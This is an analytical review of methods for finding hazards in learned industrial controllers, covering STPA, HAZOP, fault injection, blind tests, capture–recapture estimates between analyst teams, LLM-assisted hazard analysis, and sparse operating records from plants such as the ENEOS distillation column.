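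The tests did find behaviour that the list didn't quite cover. UCA-4 in the drone analysis is avoidance without "sufficient magnitude", but in the 9 m/s wind the network reacted too strongly as well as too weakly. Senczyszyn and colleagues put both reactions under UCA-4. An analyst who compared the flights with the list strictly would have added an entry for the excessive reaction.

The researchers then planned extra training of 3 million steps at each wind level and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles. They did not publish the results, so the demonstration shows that the method can find weaknesses but not that it can fix them. They also say that the method can't guarantee to find every loss scenario. One reason is that a full search would take about 1.6 million runs, with 20 runs for each of the 78,125 combinations of seven kinds of disturbance at five levels each.

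### A learned controller for a reactor cooling loop

In a 2026 conference paper, *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor*, Montana, Jacobs and colleagues at the University of Sheffield and Rolls-Royce studied a submarine reactor that has lost its coolant pumps. Instead of shutting down, the reactor could run at low power on natural circulation, in which hot water rises, cools and sinks without a pump. The study used a simplified simulation and no hardware, and it did not start from a hazard analysis.

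The simulated loop has two legs, each with a heat exchanger that removes heat and four heaters that stand in for the reactor's power. Every few moments, the network chooses which heaters to switch on, based on the submarine's tilt and recent temperature readings from one sensor in each leg. In training, it gained a point for each heater that was on and lost points if the temperature passed a limit.

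In one run, the researchers tilted the loop by 35 degrees and later injected a fault that weakened the heat exchange. The network switched off some heaters after the tilt and more after the fault. It had no direct reading of the fault and could respond only to the temperatures. A single run can show that a good response is possible, but it can't establish how often the network would respond well.

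They tested sensor errors more thoroughly. At each step, a program worked out which small change in the readings would make the network least certain of its choice, and shifted the readings that way. They trained the network with errors of 1 K. In the tests, after an initial transient, it kept the temperature below the limit with errors of up to 4 K, but not with larger ones.

The 4 K figure applies to that kind of error. Readings that make the network uncertain are not necessarily the most dangerous. A sensor that always reads 4 K too low might be worse, because the network would receive a reading of 334 K when the water had reached the limit of about 338 K. Montana and colleagues do not report a test with a stuck or steadily wrong sensor.

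Such a test would be worthwhile because Montana and colleagues found that the network switches on all the heaters when one leg is much hotter than the other. They found this by plotting the network's choices and training a decision tree, a set of if-then rules, to imitate them. The tree matched up to 97% of the choices. They consider the behavior undesirable but arguably harmless, since the simulated physics keeps the legs at similar temperatures. But a failed sensor could report a large difference that isn't there. If one sensor stuck at a low value while both legs were near the limit, the network might turn on full heat. Inspecting the network therefore helps testers choose which fault to inject.

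### Learning programs that search for failures

Engineers can also train a second program to search for loss scenarios. *STPA-RL* (Chang, Kwon and Kwon, 2024) applies this method to railway platform screen doors, which have a conventional controller. Human analysts complete STPA up to the list of unsafe control actions, and the learning program then does the search.

The program chooses between "open" and "close" in 24 states, which combine four door positions, three train states and the presence or absence of an obstacle, giving 48 pairs of state and command. Rules based on the STPA mark one command in each state as safe and the other as unsafe, and the program earns a reward for choosing the safe one. It still makes some unsafe choices after training. Chang and colleagues recorded the steps that led to each unsafe choice in 1,000 simulated episodes and derived 38 loss scenarios.

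The most frequent hazard, at 38% of the total, was a door that doesn't close when the train is ready to leave. This share depends on which mistakes the learning program kept making, so it doesn't estimate how often real doors fail. Analysts could have checked all 48 pairs by hand, so the method would be more useful for a larger system, where Chang and colleagues say they still need to test it.

Any mistake in the rules of such a search also carries over into its results. The published rules reward opening the door whenever there is an obstacle, even if the train is moving, although a door opening on a moving train is the first hazard on the list. In one loss scenario, the program opens the door of a moving train because of an obstacle, and the analysis counts this step as safe. It counts only the next "open" command, after the obstacle has gone, as unsafe.

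Moradi, Van Acker and Denil (2023), in *Failure Identification Using Model-Implemented Fault Injection with Domain Knowledge-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, search for faults instead of commands. They tested conventional cruise control and emergency braking in simulated cars. A learning program alters a chosen signal at every step, and its reward rises as the car gets closer to breaking a safety requirement, such as a minimum distance from the car in front. The program can therefore learn a changing pattern of errors, which a fixed fault such as a stuck sensor would not produce.

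They compared it with random fault injection that used about the same computing time. In the longer searches, they first tuned the learning program's settings.

| Search | Dangerous faults, cruise control | Dangerous faults, emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| Random, about 70,000 runs | 0 | 0 |
| Learning program, same time | 10 | 1 |
| Random, about 450,000 runs | 1 | 3 |
| Learning program with tuning, same time | 10 | 6 |

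The advantage over random injection is clear for cruise control and smaller for emergency braking, where random search found the most severe fault, though by a negligible margin. Some of the ten cruise-control faults may be variants of one another, since each training run searches for the worst violation rather than a new kind. About 70,000 random runs found nothing in a system that had dangerous faults, so a clean result may mean little. Moradi and colleagues say that their own method may also miss faults.

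For the boron controller, a similar program could vary the meter's reading by up to 2% and be rewarded for pushing the axial offset away from its reference. If it succeeded, engineers would know that small errors can lead to H-1, though they would still have to judge whether a real meter could produce that pattern of errors.

### Hazards that nobody listed

A test that monitors the plant's state can find unsafe actions that are missing from the list. Suppose a fault makes the boron controller alternate between boration and dilution. A test that checks only for the four listed unsafe actions might record nothing, but one that monitors the axial offset would record a violation, whatever the cause. ARCADE takes this approach, deriving its 510 dangerous commands and pairs from plant limits rather than an analyst's list. Hahn and colleagues did not compare them with an STPA of Asherah, a comparison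 that would have shown how many of them human analysts miss.

People still choose the limits, and the tests detect a hazard only if it breaks one of them. ARCADE's eight limits don't include the axial offset, so a command that pushed the power to the bottom of the core would count as harmless unless it also disturbed the temperatures, levels or pressures.

People also choose the faults. Moradi and colleagues had to specify the signal, the type of fault and its range before their program could search, and in the cruise-control test it altered only the car's speed signal. Engineers can rely less on these choices by injecting effects instead of causes. A blocked pipe, a jammed valve and a broken pump can all stop the flow of borated water, so one "no flow" test covers all three, even any the analysts didn't think of.

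The number of effects is manageable. The boron controller has seven kinds of feedback. If each can be frozen, steadily wrong, noisy, late or missing, there are 35 single faults and 525 pairs of faults on different signals. On a model as fast as Framatome's, which takes 20 seconds for each 48-hour rollout, running all 560 cases would take about three hours from one starting state, or 13 days from 100. These tests would cover many unlisted causes, but not errors that change over time in ways the five types don't include, or physical effects that the simulator leaves out.

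## Testing the hazard analyses themselves: blind tests and comparisons between analysts

Researchers can also test hazard analysts by giving them a system whose hazards someone else already knows and counting how many they find, or by giving the same system to two teams and comparing their lists. No published test of either kind appears to have used a learned plant controller. The results below come mostly from conventional plant controls, military equipment and human factors research.

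### A blind test on an emergency cooling turbine

In a blind test, analysts study a design that has already had an incident, without being told about the incident. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, ran one on a conventional nuclear control system. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes it as a test of several methods to see which could identify the accident.

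The system controls the steam turbines that drive the pumps for high-pressure coolant injection (HPCI) and reactor core isolation cooling (RCIC). Both supply water to a boiling-water reactor when its normal supply fails. An admission valve lets steam into the turbine when the plant needs water, and the controller regulates the turbine's speed with a second valve, the governor valve. The controller waits for an "enable" signal from a switch on the admission valve. If the turbine turns too fast, it trips and the pump stops.

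Thomas's *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* plots the turbine's speed during the incident, in which no component failed. The plot marks the start signal at 0% and the enable signal at 17%, which seem to be positions of the admission valve. If so, steam was driving the turbine before the controller took charge, and the speed climbed towards the trip point.

The STPA diagram showed the valves, the speed and flow measurements, the enable signal and the operator's options, such as switching to manual control. One unsafe control action the analysts listed was a command to open the governor valve further during an accident when the turbine is already running too fast, whatever the flow. They gave 14 possible causes for it. The cause that most closely matched the incident was an enable signal that comes too late because the switch is set to respond at too high a valve position. Other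 causes included a sluggish admission valve, a flow sensor working outside its range, and a governor valve whose opening isn't the size assumed for its position.

Thomas concludes that STPA identified the problem, which seems fair. But he doesn't report how many entries the analysis contained, and a longer list is more likely to include a match. He also gives no results for the other methods, so we can't tell from the slides whether STPA did better.

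The test covered a single incident. If analysts using STPA found only 5% of such incidents, they would still have had a 5% chance of finding this one, so their success rules out only rates below 5% at 95% confidence. By the 3/n rule, they would have to find all of about 60 incidents to show, at the same confidence, that they find at least 95%.

The choice of incident may also have favoured STPA, which its developers designed to find accidents without component failures, over methods that start from broken parts. Such an incident is still a reasonable choice for a learned controller, since three of the four loss scenarios in the boron illustration involve no broken part. Thomas was not a neutral reporter. He helped to develop STPA, and the transcript of a 2013 meeting with the regulator's advisers lists him among EPRI's representatives.

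### Other comparisons of methods

That transcript, NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), records why EPRI had compared methods. Ray Torok, an EPRI project manager, said that engineers at its member companies found traditional failure analysis less effective than they wanted for digital controls. In one traditional method, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts assume that a part fails and trace the effects upwards through the system. Torok said that much of this effort goes into failures with no bearing on safety. A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works down to the combinations of faults that could cause it. Torok guessed that starting from the top might cut a 1,000-page FMEA to 100 pages. He also noted that software with no faults can still cause trouble if its requirements are wrong.

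EPRI and Sandia later scored a range of methods against six criteria, such as whether a method reveals new interactions that digital equipment makes possible. Williams and Clark report in *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees* that no single method was adequate for digital systems in nuclear plants. STPA and fault trees each scored well, and a combination of the two scored better. The scores are judgements about what the methods can do, not counts of the known hazards each method found.

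Williams and Clark combined STPA with a fault tree on a bench-top rig with conventional controls, in which a pump and a valve keep water in a tank. An ordinary fault tree for the tank running dry had seven basic events. Adding unsafe control actions from STPA raised this to 30, and the larger tree gave 176 combinations of events that could empty the tank. Hardware failures alone made up 12 of these, unsafe control actions alone made up 96, and the other 68 mixed the two. The ordinary tree covers only hardware failures, so it left out 164 of the combinations, but the rig had no known incidents against which to check the larger tree.

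Koivisto applied STPA to the backup cooling system of a refuelling pool at the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. The analysis identified all the hazard scenarios that earlier analysts had found with several methods, including FMEA and an analysis of human errors. This is good evidence that STPA can replace a mixture of older methods on such a system. The comparison can't reveal scenarios that both the old and new analyses missed.

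Teikari (2014), in *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems*, reviewed the evidence for VTT and found that in some systems STPA had exposed faults that traditional methods had overlooked, but still wanted more experience from people independent of the method. Thomas, Birla and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC*, described seminars and workshops for 59 NRC staff, who ranged from summer hires to people with more than 20 years' experience. Participants used STPA to find real control-system flaws that teams using traditional methods had missed. The staff were concerned, however, that the quality of an analysis depends on the analysts' competence and that the NRC had no criteria for judging it.

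### A chemical plant from design to commissioning

Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in the Danish study *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, counted what each method found on one plant. They followed a batch distillation unit at the company Grindsted Products from design to commissioning in November 1980. The unit separated methanol from a urethane product under a conventional programmed controller. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, had argued that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated.

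The team applied four methods in turn. The first was a HAZOP of each part of the plant that could hold material or energy. In the second, "action error analysis", they considered what would happen at each of the 15 steps in the operating procedure if the operator acted too early, too late, for too long or in the wrong direction, or made one of six other kinds of error. This closely resembles STPA's search for unsafe control actions, with an operator giving the commands. The third was a checklist based on about 2,000 accident reports, and the fourth was a set of checks by the safety officer.

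Together the methods found about 200 significant sources of hazard identifiable from the diagrams. The numbers in the third column are calculated from the published percentages.

| Method, in order of use | Share found so far | Hazards added | Working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | 35% | about 70 | 25 |
| Action error analysis | 99% | about 128 | 45 |
| Accident checklist | 99.5% | about 1 | 1.5 |
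| Safety officer's checks | 100% | about 1 | 24 |

The HAZOP missed almost two-thirds of the hazards, although Taylor and colleagues considered it complete in principle for disturbances in the plant. Ladkin calls this relative completeness. Taylor and colleagues explain that the team did not have the operating procedures when it did the HAZOP. In a batch plant, what counts as normal changes from one step to the next, so the team could easily overlook a valve left open from the previous step.

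The table doesn't show that action error analysis is the better method. The team used it second, and nobody recorded how many of the first 70 hazards it would have found by itself. Each method also added about 2.8 hazards per working hour, so HAZOP's lower share may partly reflect the shorter time the team spent on it.

Commissioning exposed about twenty more hazards, which reduced the completeness of the desk analyses to about 90%. The published list of commissioning problems includes several that would be familiar to anyone who works with learned controllers:

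- A temperature control loop had the wrong sign, much like the merged training records behind UCA-2.
- When the plant stopped, liquid no longer flowed over one temperature sensor, which then measured the pipe's electric heating instead.
- A weighing device stopped the filling of a drum at 100 kg, but the pointer drifted on to 107 kg. If the operator pressed the button again, the device would no longer stop the flow.

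The most serious problem was that a single fault in the controller's output circuits could open the bottom valve of the distillation vessel at any time and release boiling methanol. The analysts had noticed the general problem months earlier, but they worded the follow-up action ambiguously and solved only part of it. A test that only compared lists of hazards would have counted this one as found.

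Taylor and colleagues propose a second measure of completeness, the share of the expected loss that comes from hazards the analysis found. By that measure, missing the valve could matter more than missing ten minor leaks. They did not calculate this share for the plant.

The 90% assumes that all the hazards were known by the end of commissioning. Taylor and colleagues wrote their report immediately afterwards and said that only several years of operation would show how well the analysis had worked. If operation had revealed another 50 hazards, the desk analyses would have found 200 out of 270, or 74%.

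The study also included two HAZOPs of similar equipment. The first, for an earlier design, recorded nine possible disturbances in the distillation section. The second recorded 19 in the corresponding parts, and the number of design changes rose from two to 12. The team had a printed list of common causes for the second HAZOP. Taylor and colleagues credit the list with stimulating ideas late in long meetings. Experience from the first analysis probably helped too.

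About 90% of the hazards the analysts identified still looked significant once the plant was built. Taylor and colleagues call this share "discrimination". It matters because a team could otherwise raise its completeness by listing every hazard it could imagine.

### Agreement between analysts, and with experts

Human-factors researchers have tried to measure completeness and false entries together. In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (2022), Adam Hulme and colleagues tested STPA and two other methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS, which search for risks in networks of people, tasks and equipment. Participants applied the methods on two occasions. The researchers compared the two attempts to measure consistency, and compared the results with a reference analysis to measure accuracy. Participants identified the most risks with STPA, but all three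 methods had only weak to moderate consistency and accuracy, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

The researchers sorted the results into hits (risks on both lists), misses (on the reference list only), false alarms (on the participant's list only) and correct rejections (on neither). Hulme, in *Testing the Reliability and Validity of Net-HARMS*, combined these into a single number, the Matthews correlation coefficient:

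MCC = (hits × correct rejections − false alarms × misses) / √(a × b × c × d)

Here a is the number of risks on the participant's list, b is the number on the reference list, and c and d are the numbers of items that each list leaves out. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The 48-row boron table can serve as an example. Suppose experts mark 20 rows as unsafe. An analyst marks 18, of which 12 match. That makes 12 hits, six false alarms, eight misses and 22 correct rejections, and the score is

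(12 × 22 − 6 × 8) / √(18 × 20 × 30 × 28) = 0.39.

If four of the six false alarms are real dangers that the experts overlooked, correcting the reference list would give 16 hits, two false alarms, eight misses and 22 correct rejections. The score would rise to 0.60 even though the analyst's work had not changed.

Dallat and Salmon, in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, asked experts to re-examine the entries scored as false alarms in a test of Net-HARMS, and found that they might be credible risks. An expert list is therefore a reasonable standard for hits and misses, but a poor one for deciding that an unexpected entry is wrong. Correct rejections, the things an analyst rightly left out, can be counted in the boron table because it has a fixed number of rows. In an open-ended search, they can't be counted unless the researchers first decide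 what belongs in the count.

Dallat and Salmon found that individual participants performed poorly, but that pooling their analyses significantly improved accuracy. If five analysts each independently find 40% of the hazards, the chance that all five miss a particular hazard is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, so the pooled list would contain about 92% of the hazards. The gain would be smaller if the analysts tended to miss the same ones.

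Differences between analysts can also distort comparisons of methods. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and Hulme) compared four methods on a hypothetical workplace. STPA had the highest hit rate, the second-lowest false alarm rate and the highest Matthews coefficient. But each method had only one analyst, so STPA may have scored well because its analyst was the best of the four.

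Accident reports provide a standard that doesn't depend on experts' opinions. In experiments published by VTT in 1985, Suokas measured the share of hazards in accident reports that a method had identified. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) gives the figure for HAZOP as 71%. In one of Suokas's cases, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards. Comparison with accident reports is probably a fairer test than agreement with an expert list, although it leaves out hazards that have not yet caused an accident.

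### Estimating what two teams both missed

The overlap between two independent hazard lists can be used to estimate the total number of hazards, including those on neither list. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch, tag and release some animals, then estimate the population from the share of tagged animals in a second catch.

Suppose team A finds 40 hazards and team B finds 30, with 24 in common. Team B found 24 of the 40 hazards on A's list, or 60%. If B was equally likely to find any hazard, its 30 hazards should also be about 60% of the total, so the total is

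40 × 30 / 24 = 50.

| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 24 | 16 |
| A missed it | 6 | 4 (estimated) |

The teams found 46 between them, and both missed an estimated four. Because the lists are so short, the estimated total of 50 has a standard error of about three from chance alone.

A larger error arises if both teams have the same blind spots. Suppose ten more hazards exist that neither team could have seen, perhaps because the control diagram omits a pipe. The teams would still find 40 and 30 with 24 in common, and the estimate would still be 50, but they would have missed 14 hazards instead of the four the estimate implies.

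Hazards that are merely hard to find can also cause this problem. Suppose a system has 80 hazards, and each team has a 90% chance of finding any one of the 40 obvious hazards and a 10% chance of finding any one of the 40 obscure ones. Each team would list about 40 hazards, with about 33 in common, giving an estimated total of 48 or 49. That estimate would imply that one or two hazards had been missed by both teams, but the actual number would be about 33.

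The estimate can also be too high. If one team uses HAZOP and the other action error analysis, they may find different kinds of hazard and have few in common. The small overlap would increase the formula's estimate of how many hazards remain.

Caseley and colleagues applied the method to two companies competing for a British defence contract. The equipment was for a mobile platform on land and was not a plant controller. Both companies worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. One spent 344 hours on three related safety tasks and the other spent 350. An independent safety auditor compared the lists halfway through the assessment phase, and a second auditor compared them at the end without seeing the first one's results.

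| | Midpoint | End |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Company 2 | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Found by at least one company | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |

At the midpoint, the first company had found an estimated 67% of the hazards and the second 49%. By the end, the estimates were 85% and 88%. Caseley and colleagues take this as a sign that the analyses had matured, and suggest that it may be reasonable to expect to find 85 to 86% of hazards early in a project.

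The final estimate implies that the two companies together missed less than one hazard, which is hard to believe. The estimated total of 46.9 is lower than the 56 hazards they had already listed at the midpoint, even excluding those from optional features that the customer later dropped. Some entries must have disappeared or merged as the designs developed, or the second auditor grouped them differently. Biologists can usually assume that a tagged animal remains the same animal, but a hazard can be reworded, split in two or removed by a design change.

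Matching the entries takes judgement. The auditors had to decide whether "exposure to excessive noise" was the same hazard as "high audible noise level", although audible noise might also reveal a soldier's position to an enemy. One company wrote "human error" where the other had three entries, including inadequate training. If the second auditor had accepted 30 matches instead of 35, the estimated total would have been about 55 hazards, of which 51 had been found.

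Both companies missed some surprisingly simple hazards. One overlooked inadequate ventilation and the other overlooked excessive vibration. They gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 hazards they both listed, but two were rated negligible by one company and catastrophic by the other. Most of the disagreements about severity came from differences in design, such as one company's use of more toxic materials.

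For a learned controller, the two teams should at least draw their own control diagrams and choose their own variables. If both teams were given the boron table's variables, they would probably overlook the borated water already on its way to the core, and their close agreement would make the list look more complete than it was. Even separate diagrams may not be enough if both teams get their information from the same supplier.

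### Language models as extra analysts

A second team is expensive, so researchers have tried language models. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) point out that the work grows quickly. Twenty commands with four types of unsafe action each can give 80 unsafe control actions, and with four types of loss scenario each, those give 320 scenarios. The researchers also hope a model can counter an engineer's tendency to look for confirmation that a design is safe.

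In Raeisdanaei and colleagues' method, engineers carry out the first two steps of STPA. OpenAI's GPT-4o then receives an image of the control diagram, the losses and hazards, and some examples, and drafts 50 unsafe control actions or loss scenarios at a time. An engineer removes the wrong ones and adds any that are missing. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report high accuracy on a conventional case from the STPA handbook. They cite earlier tests of other models and methods in which at most about half the output was correct.

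Accuracy here means the share of the model's entries that an engineer accepts as relevant to the system, so a high score is not evidence of completeness. GPT-4o may also have learned from the handbook, which is public. Thomas's slides are public too, so the HPCI/RCIC incident would no longer be a blind test for a language model.

In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to identify hazards for an application that recommends hiking trails. The application contains a learned model but doesn't control a plant. They identified 145 possible losses and 20 groups of people with an interest in the application. From these, GPT-4o generated 1,159 hazards in a few minutes, for less than two dollars. After it merged similar entries under human supervision, 50 remained. The researchers said they would not have anticipated some of these, such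 as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. Others, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are missing features, which ordinary STPA would not count as hazards.

The reduction from 1,159 entries to 50 shows why the length of a model's list is a poor measure of its value. Hong and colleagues did not compare the 50 with an independent list made by people, so the study can't show what the model missed. Newer models are much better than GPT-4o, so the error rates in these studies are probably a poor guide to how current models perform.

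Engineers who use a model as the second team in a capture–recapture estimate have to remove its wrong entries first. Suppose a human team lists 30 unsafe actions and a model lists 50, of which engineers accept 36. If 24 of those are on both lists, the estimated total is 30 × 36 / 24 = 45. Leaving in the 14 wrong entries would raise the estimate to 62.5. The engineers would also have to judge the model's entries without knowing which ones the human team had found. Otherwise, they might accept familiar ideas too readily and reject unexpected ones.

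Two runs of the same language model don't count as two independent teams, because both use the same trained network and, usually, the same diagram. Models from different companies may also have been trained on many of the same documents. If all the published analyses of reactor controls overlook some effect, the models may miss it too, and so may human analysts who learned from those documents. It is therefore safer to use a language model to find additional entries than to use its results to estimate how many remain.

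### How to run a blind test on a learned plant controller

Blind tests of hazard analyses for conventional plants depend on past incidents, which are rare. With a learned controller, engineers can create the defects themselves. They could train 20 versions of the boron controller, each with one planted defect, such as training records that have mixed signs or lack sudden reversals in demand. An STPA team would receive the design documents and training records but would not be told about the defects. If the team identified 15 of the 20, its detection rate would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%.

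Somebody had to think of each planted defect, so planted defects may be easier to find than real ones. The failed Framatome rollouts avoid this problem because nobody planned them. An STPA team could analyse the four networks without seeing the 206 rollouts in which a network running alone left the axial offset band. A second team could then compare those failures with the hazards the first team had listed. The 206 failures would not count as separate trials, because many may have the same cause. The second team would first have to group them by cause, and would face the same problems of judgement that the auditors had with noise and human error.

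## Operating experience: what has been recorded and how much would be needed

Operation in a real plant exposes a controller to faults, weather and mistakes that nobody planned. Several learned controllers have run industrial equipment, one of them for more than four years. Their owners and suppliers have published energy savings and how long the controllers have run, but very few counts of upsets, overrides or returns to conventional control. An analyst would need those counts to check a list of unsafe actions.

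### The ENEOS Materials distillation column

The longest public record from a chemical plant comes from Yokkaichi in Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators at one distillation column used to adjust two valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible despite changes in the weather. On 17 January 2022, a controller that the automation company Yokogawa had trained by reinforcement learning took over both valves.

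The trial ended on 21 February after 35 days (840 hours). Yokogawa (2022) reported that "basically, no human intervention was required", which leaves room for exceptions. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that there had been no manual takeover and no product outside its specification. Control Global reported his remarks in *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article that Yokogawa sponsored.

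Operators sometimes doubted the controller during the 35 days, although the count of takeovers was zero. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls several phone calls from operators asking if they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. A list of those calls, with the state of the column at each one, would be more useful to an analyst than the takeover count.

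After a maintenance shutdown, the controller went back into service. Yokogawa (2023) reported almost a year of stable operation, through changes of about 40 °C in the outside temperature, with 40% less steam than under manual control. By 2026, Sakura put the total at more than four years without "model-related problems". Nobody has published a definition of that phrase, and it might exclude a stuck sensor or a lost connection, although both would count in a hazard analysis as possible causes of an unsafe action.

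### Other process plants

ENEOS, the refiner in the same group, runs two units at its Kawasaki refinery with a system it developed with the AI company Preferred Networks. The system has been in continuous operation on a butadiene unit since January 2023, where it adjusts nine valves, and on a crude oil unit since January 2024, where it adjusts 13 valves and monitors up to 930 sensors. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023) and *ENEOS and PFN Begin World's First AI-Based Autonomous Operation* (2024) report better results than under manual control, and ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes both units as in regular operation. None of these accounts gives the number of upsets or overrides. They also don't explain how the system chooses its commands, so it may be only partly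 learned.

The same doubt applies to a gas-turbine controller that Siemens Energy and Dubai's electricity and water authority (DEWA) developed in 2019. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists it among real-world cases but describes it as based on a thermodynamic digital twin, which need not involve a learned rule.

Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several of its reinforcement-learning controllers were running acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Early results included a 10% to 15% reduction in the use of steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and a "significant decrease" in manual intervention. This implies that operators still intervened sometimes, but Yokogawa gave no figures for interventions, and a detailed evaluation was still under way.

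Gu, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control*, describe learned controllers that their company, Liveline Technologies, has run on polymer production lines for the car industry since 2023. The company manages more than 200 pairs of models on ten lines. Each pair consists of a learned simulator for one product and a controller trained on that simulator. Gu and colleagues report that nobody has attributed a safety incident to learned control. A conventional PID loop always runs in parallel, and it has taken over while engineers changed models and during an early deployment when the learned controller's set points went beyond what operators found comfortable. The figures come from the company's own dashboards, and no outsider has audited them.

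### Cooling and heating systems

The cooling systems in Google's data centres have pumps, valves and safety limits like those of a process plant. Gamble and Gao (2018) announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that a system which had previously only advised operators was now controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and the system chooses the best action within its limits. Over nine months, the energy saving rose from 12% to about 30%.

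Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the system switches itself to a neutral state if it breaks a safety constraint. Gamble and Gao do not say how many times either happened, and Google does not appear to have published a later service record.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the data centres as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning, because the system might be a form of predictive control. However, in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google and DeepMind, call their reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to the one in the data centres. The label makes little difference to a hazard analysis, because the commands depend on networks fitted to data either way.

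Luo and colleagues give the most detailed public account of what goes wrong in operation. They tested their controller for three months each at a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. It alternated daily with a conventional controller made by Trane, and used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It kept temperatures and flows within their limits about as often as the conventional controller did.

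Bad sensor data caused some of the trouble. The researchers had found stuck readings, sudden jumps and physically impossible values in the plant's data, and some sensors used different units from the limits. Similar problems came up during operation, and the team noticed some of them only by watching the controller closely or after it had been "kicked out" of control. At other times, the limits contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted command. A hazard analyst could turn each of these problems into a loss scenario. The mismatched units closely resemble the opposite signs behind UCA-2.

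A much shorter test shows how far real performance can differ from simulation. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller that ran the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt for three days. In a 90-day simulation, the water fell short of its target temperature by 0.9 K under the learned controller and 1.1 K under the conventional one. In the real network, the shortfalls were 3.5 K and 1.1 K. The simulation had also predicted lower operating costs, but the real costs were slightly higher. Engineers had calibrated the simulator with measurements from the factory, and its energy totals were within about 6% of the real ones.

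### What incident reports record

American nuclear plants report events such as reactor trips to the NRC on a standard form. The form has boxes for the cause, system, component and manufacturer of a failed part, but none for how a controller got its rule, though the plant's staff could mention that in the written description. Three of the four loss scenarios in the boron illustration involve no failed part, so the boxes would be little help in finding such events.

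The US Chemical Safety Board requires companies to report accidental releases that cause death, serious injury or substantial property damage. The first report covers details such as the chemical, the amount released and the number of casualties. The Board would find out that a learned controller was in use only if it opened an investigation and examined the control system.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI, has the opposite weakness. Its entries are all supposed to involve AI, but they depend largely on news coverage, so an upset that ends when an operator switches to manual control is unlikely to be recorded.

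A search of these collections could therefore find no incidents involving learned plant controllers even if some had happened. The nuclear industry already uses language models extensively to search and group event reports (Bye, 2026, *AI and Operational Boundaries*), but they can't find a detail that nobody wrote down. Reporting schemes would need to record whether a controller was learned, which version was running, and whether a person or an automatic safeguard ended the event.

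### Why the records are so thin

Lademann and colleagues point out that few plants use learned controllers and that most research stays in simulation. Bye discusses what using a learned tank-level controller in a nuclear plant would require, and recommends confining the controller to a limited set of inputs and outputs.

The controllers in service have limited authority. At Yokkaichi, the learned controller moves two valves within rule-based limits, and the plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns stay active. Google kept its system to a narrower range of conditions than it could have used, and planned to widen the range later. A good record within narrow limits is weak evidence that a controller would perform well within wider ones, because the narrow limits may have stopped some of its commands from reaching the plant.

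Most of the accounts come from companies that sell or own the systems. These companies have much more reason to publish a 40% saving in steam than a list of overrides, which could also reveal details of the process to competitors.

Safeguards also end many events before anyone has to report them. In Darmstadt, the conventional controller takes over if the water in the middle of a storage tank leaves the 45 to 85 °C range during production. The learned controller resumes once the temperature is back in range. Lademann and colleagues include the effect of these takeovers in the overall temperature shortfall but do not count them. A shortfall of 3.5 K could come from a small, steady error or from a few serious ones, and a hazard analyst would need to know which.

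### What event-free hours prove

The 3/n rule for failure-free rollouts has a counterpart for continuous operation. If dangerous events occur at random at a constant rate, and none occurs in T hours, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/T per hour.

| Record | Hours under learned control | Upper limit, if no dangerous event occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Darmstadt heating network, 3 days | 72 | one per 24 hours |
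| Yokkaichi, first trial | 840 | one per 280 hours |
| One of the two cooling sites, alternate days for 3 months | about 1,100 | one per 370 hours |
| Yokkaichi, four years | about 35,000 | one per 11,700 hours |
| Needed to show one per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | one per 100,000 hours |

The Yokkaichi trial was an achievement, but it lasted only 280 hours, less than 12 days. A controller that caused a dangerous event every four days on average would still have about a 5% chance of completing the trial without one. The four-year record is far stronger evidence. By the same 5% standard, it sets an upper limit of one event every 16 months on average.

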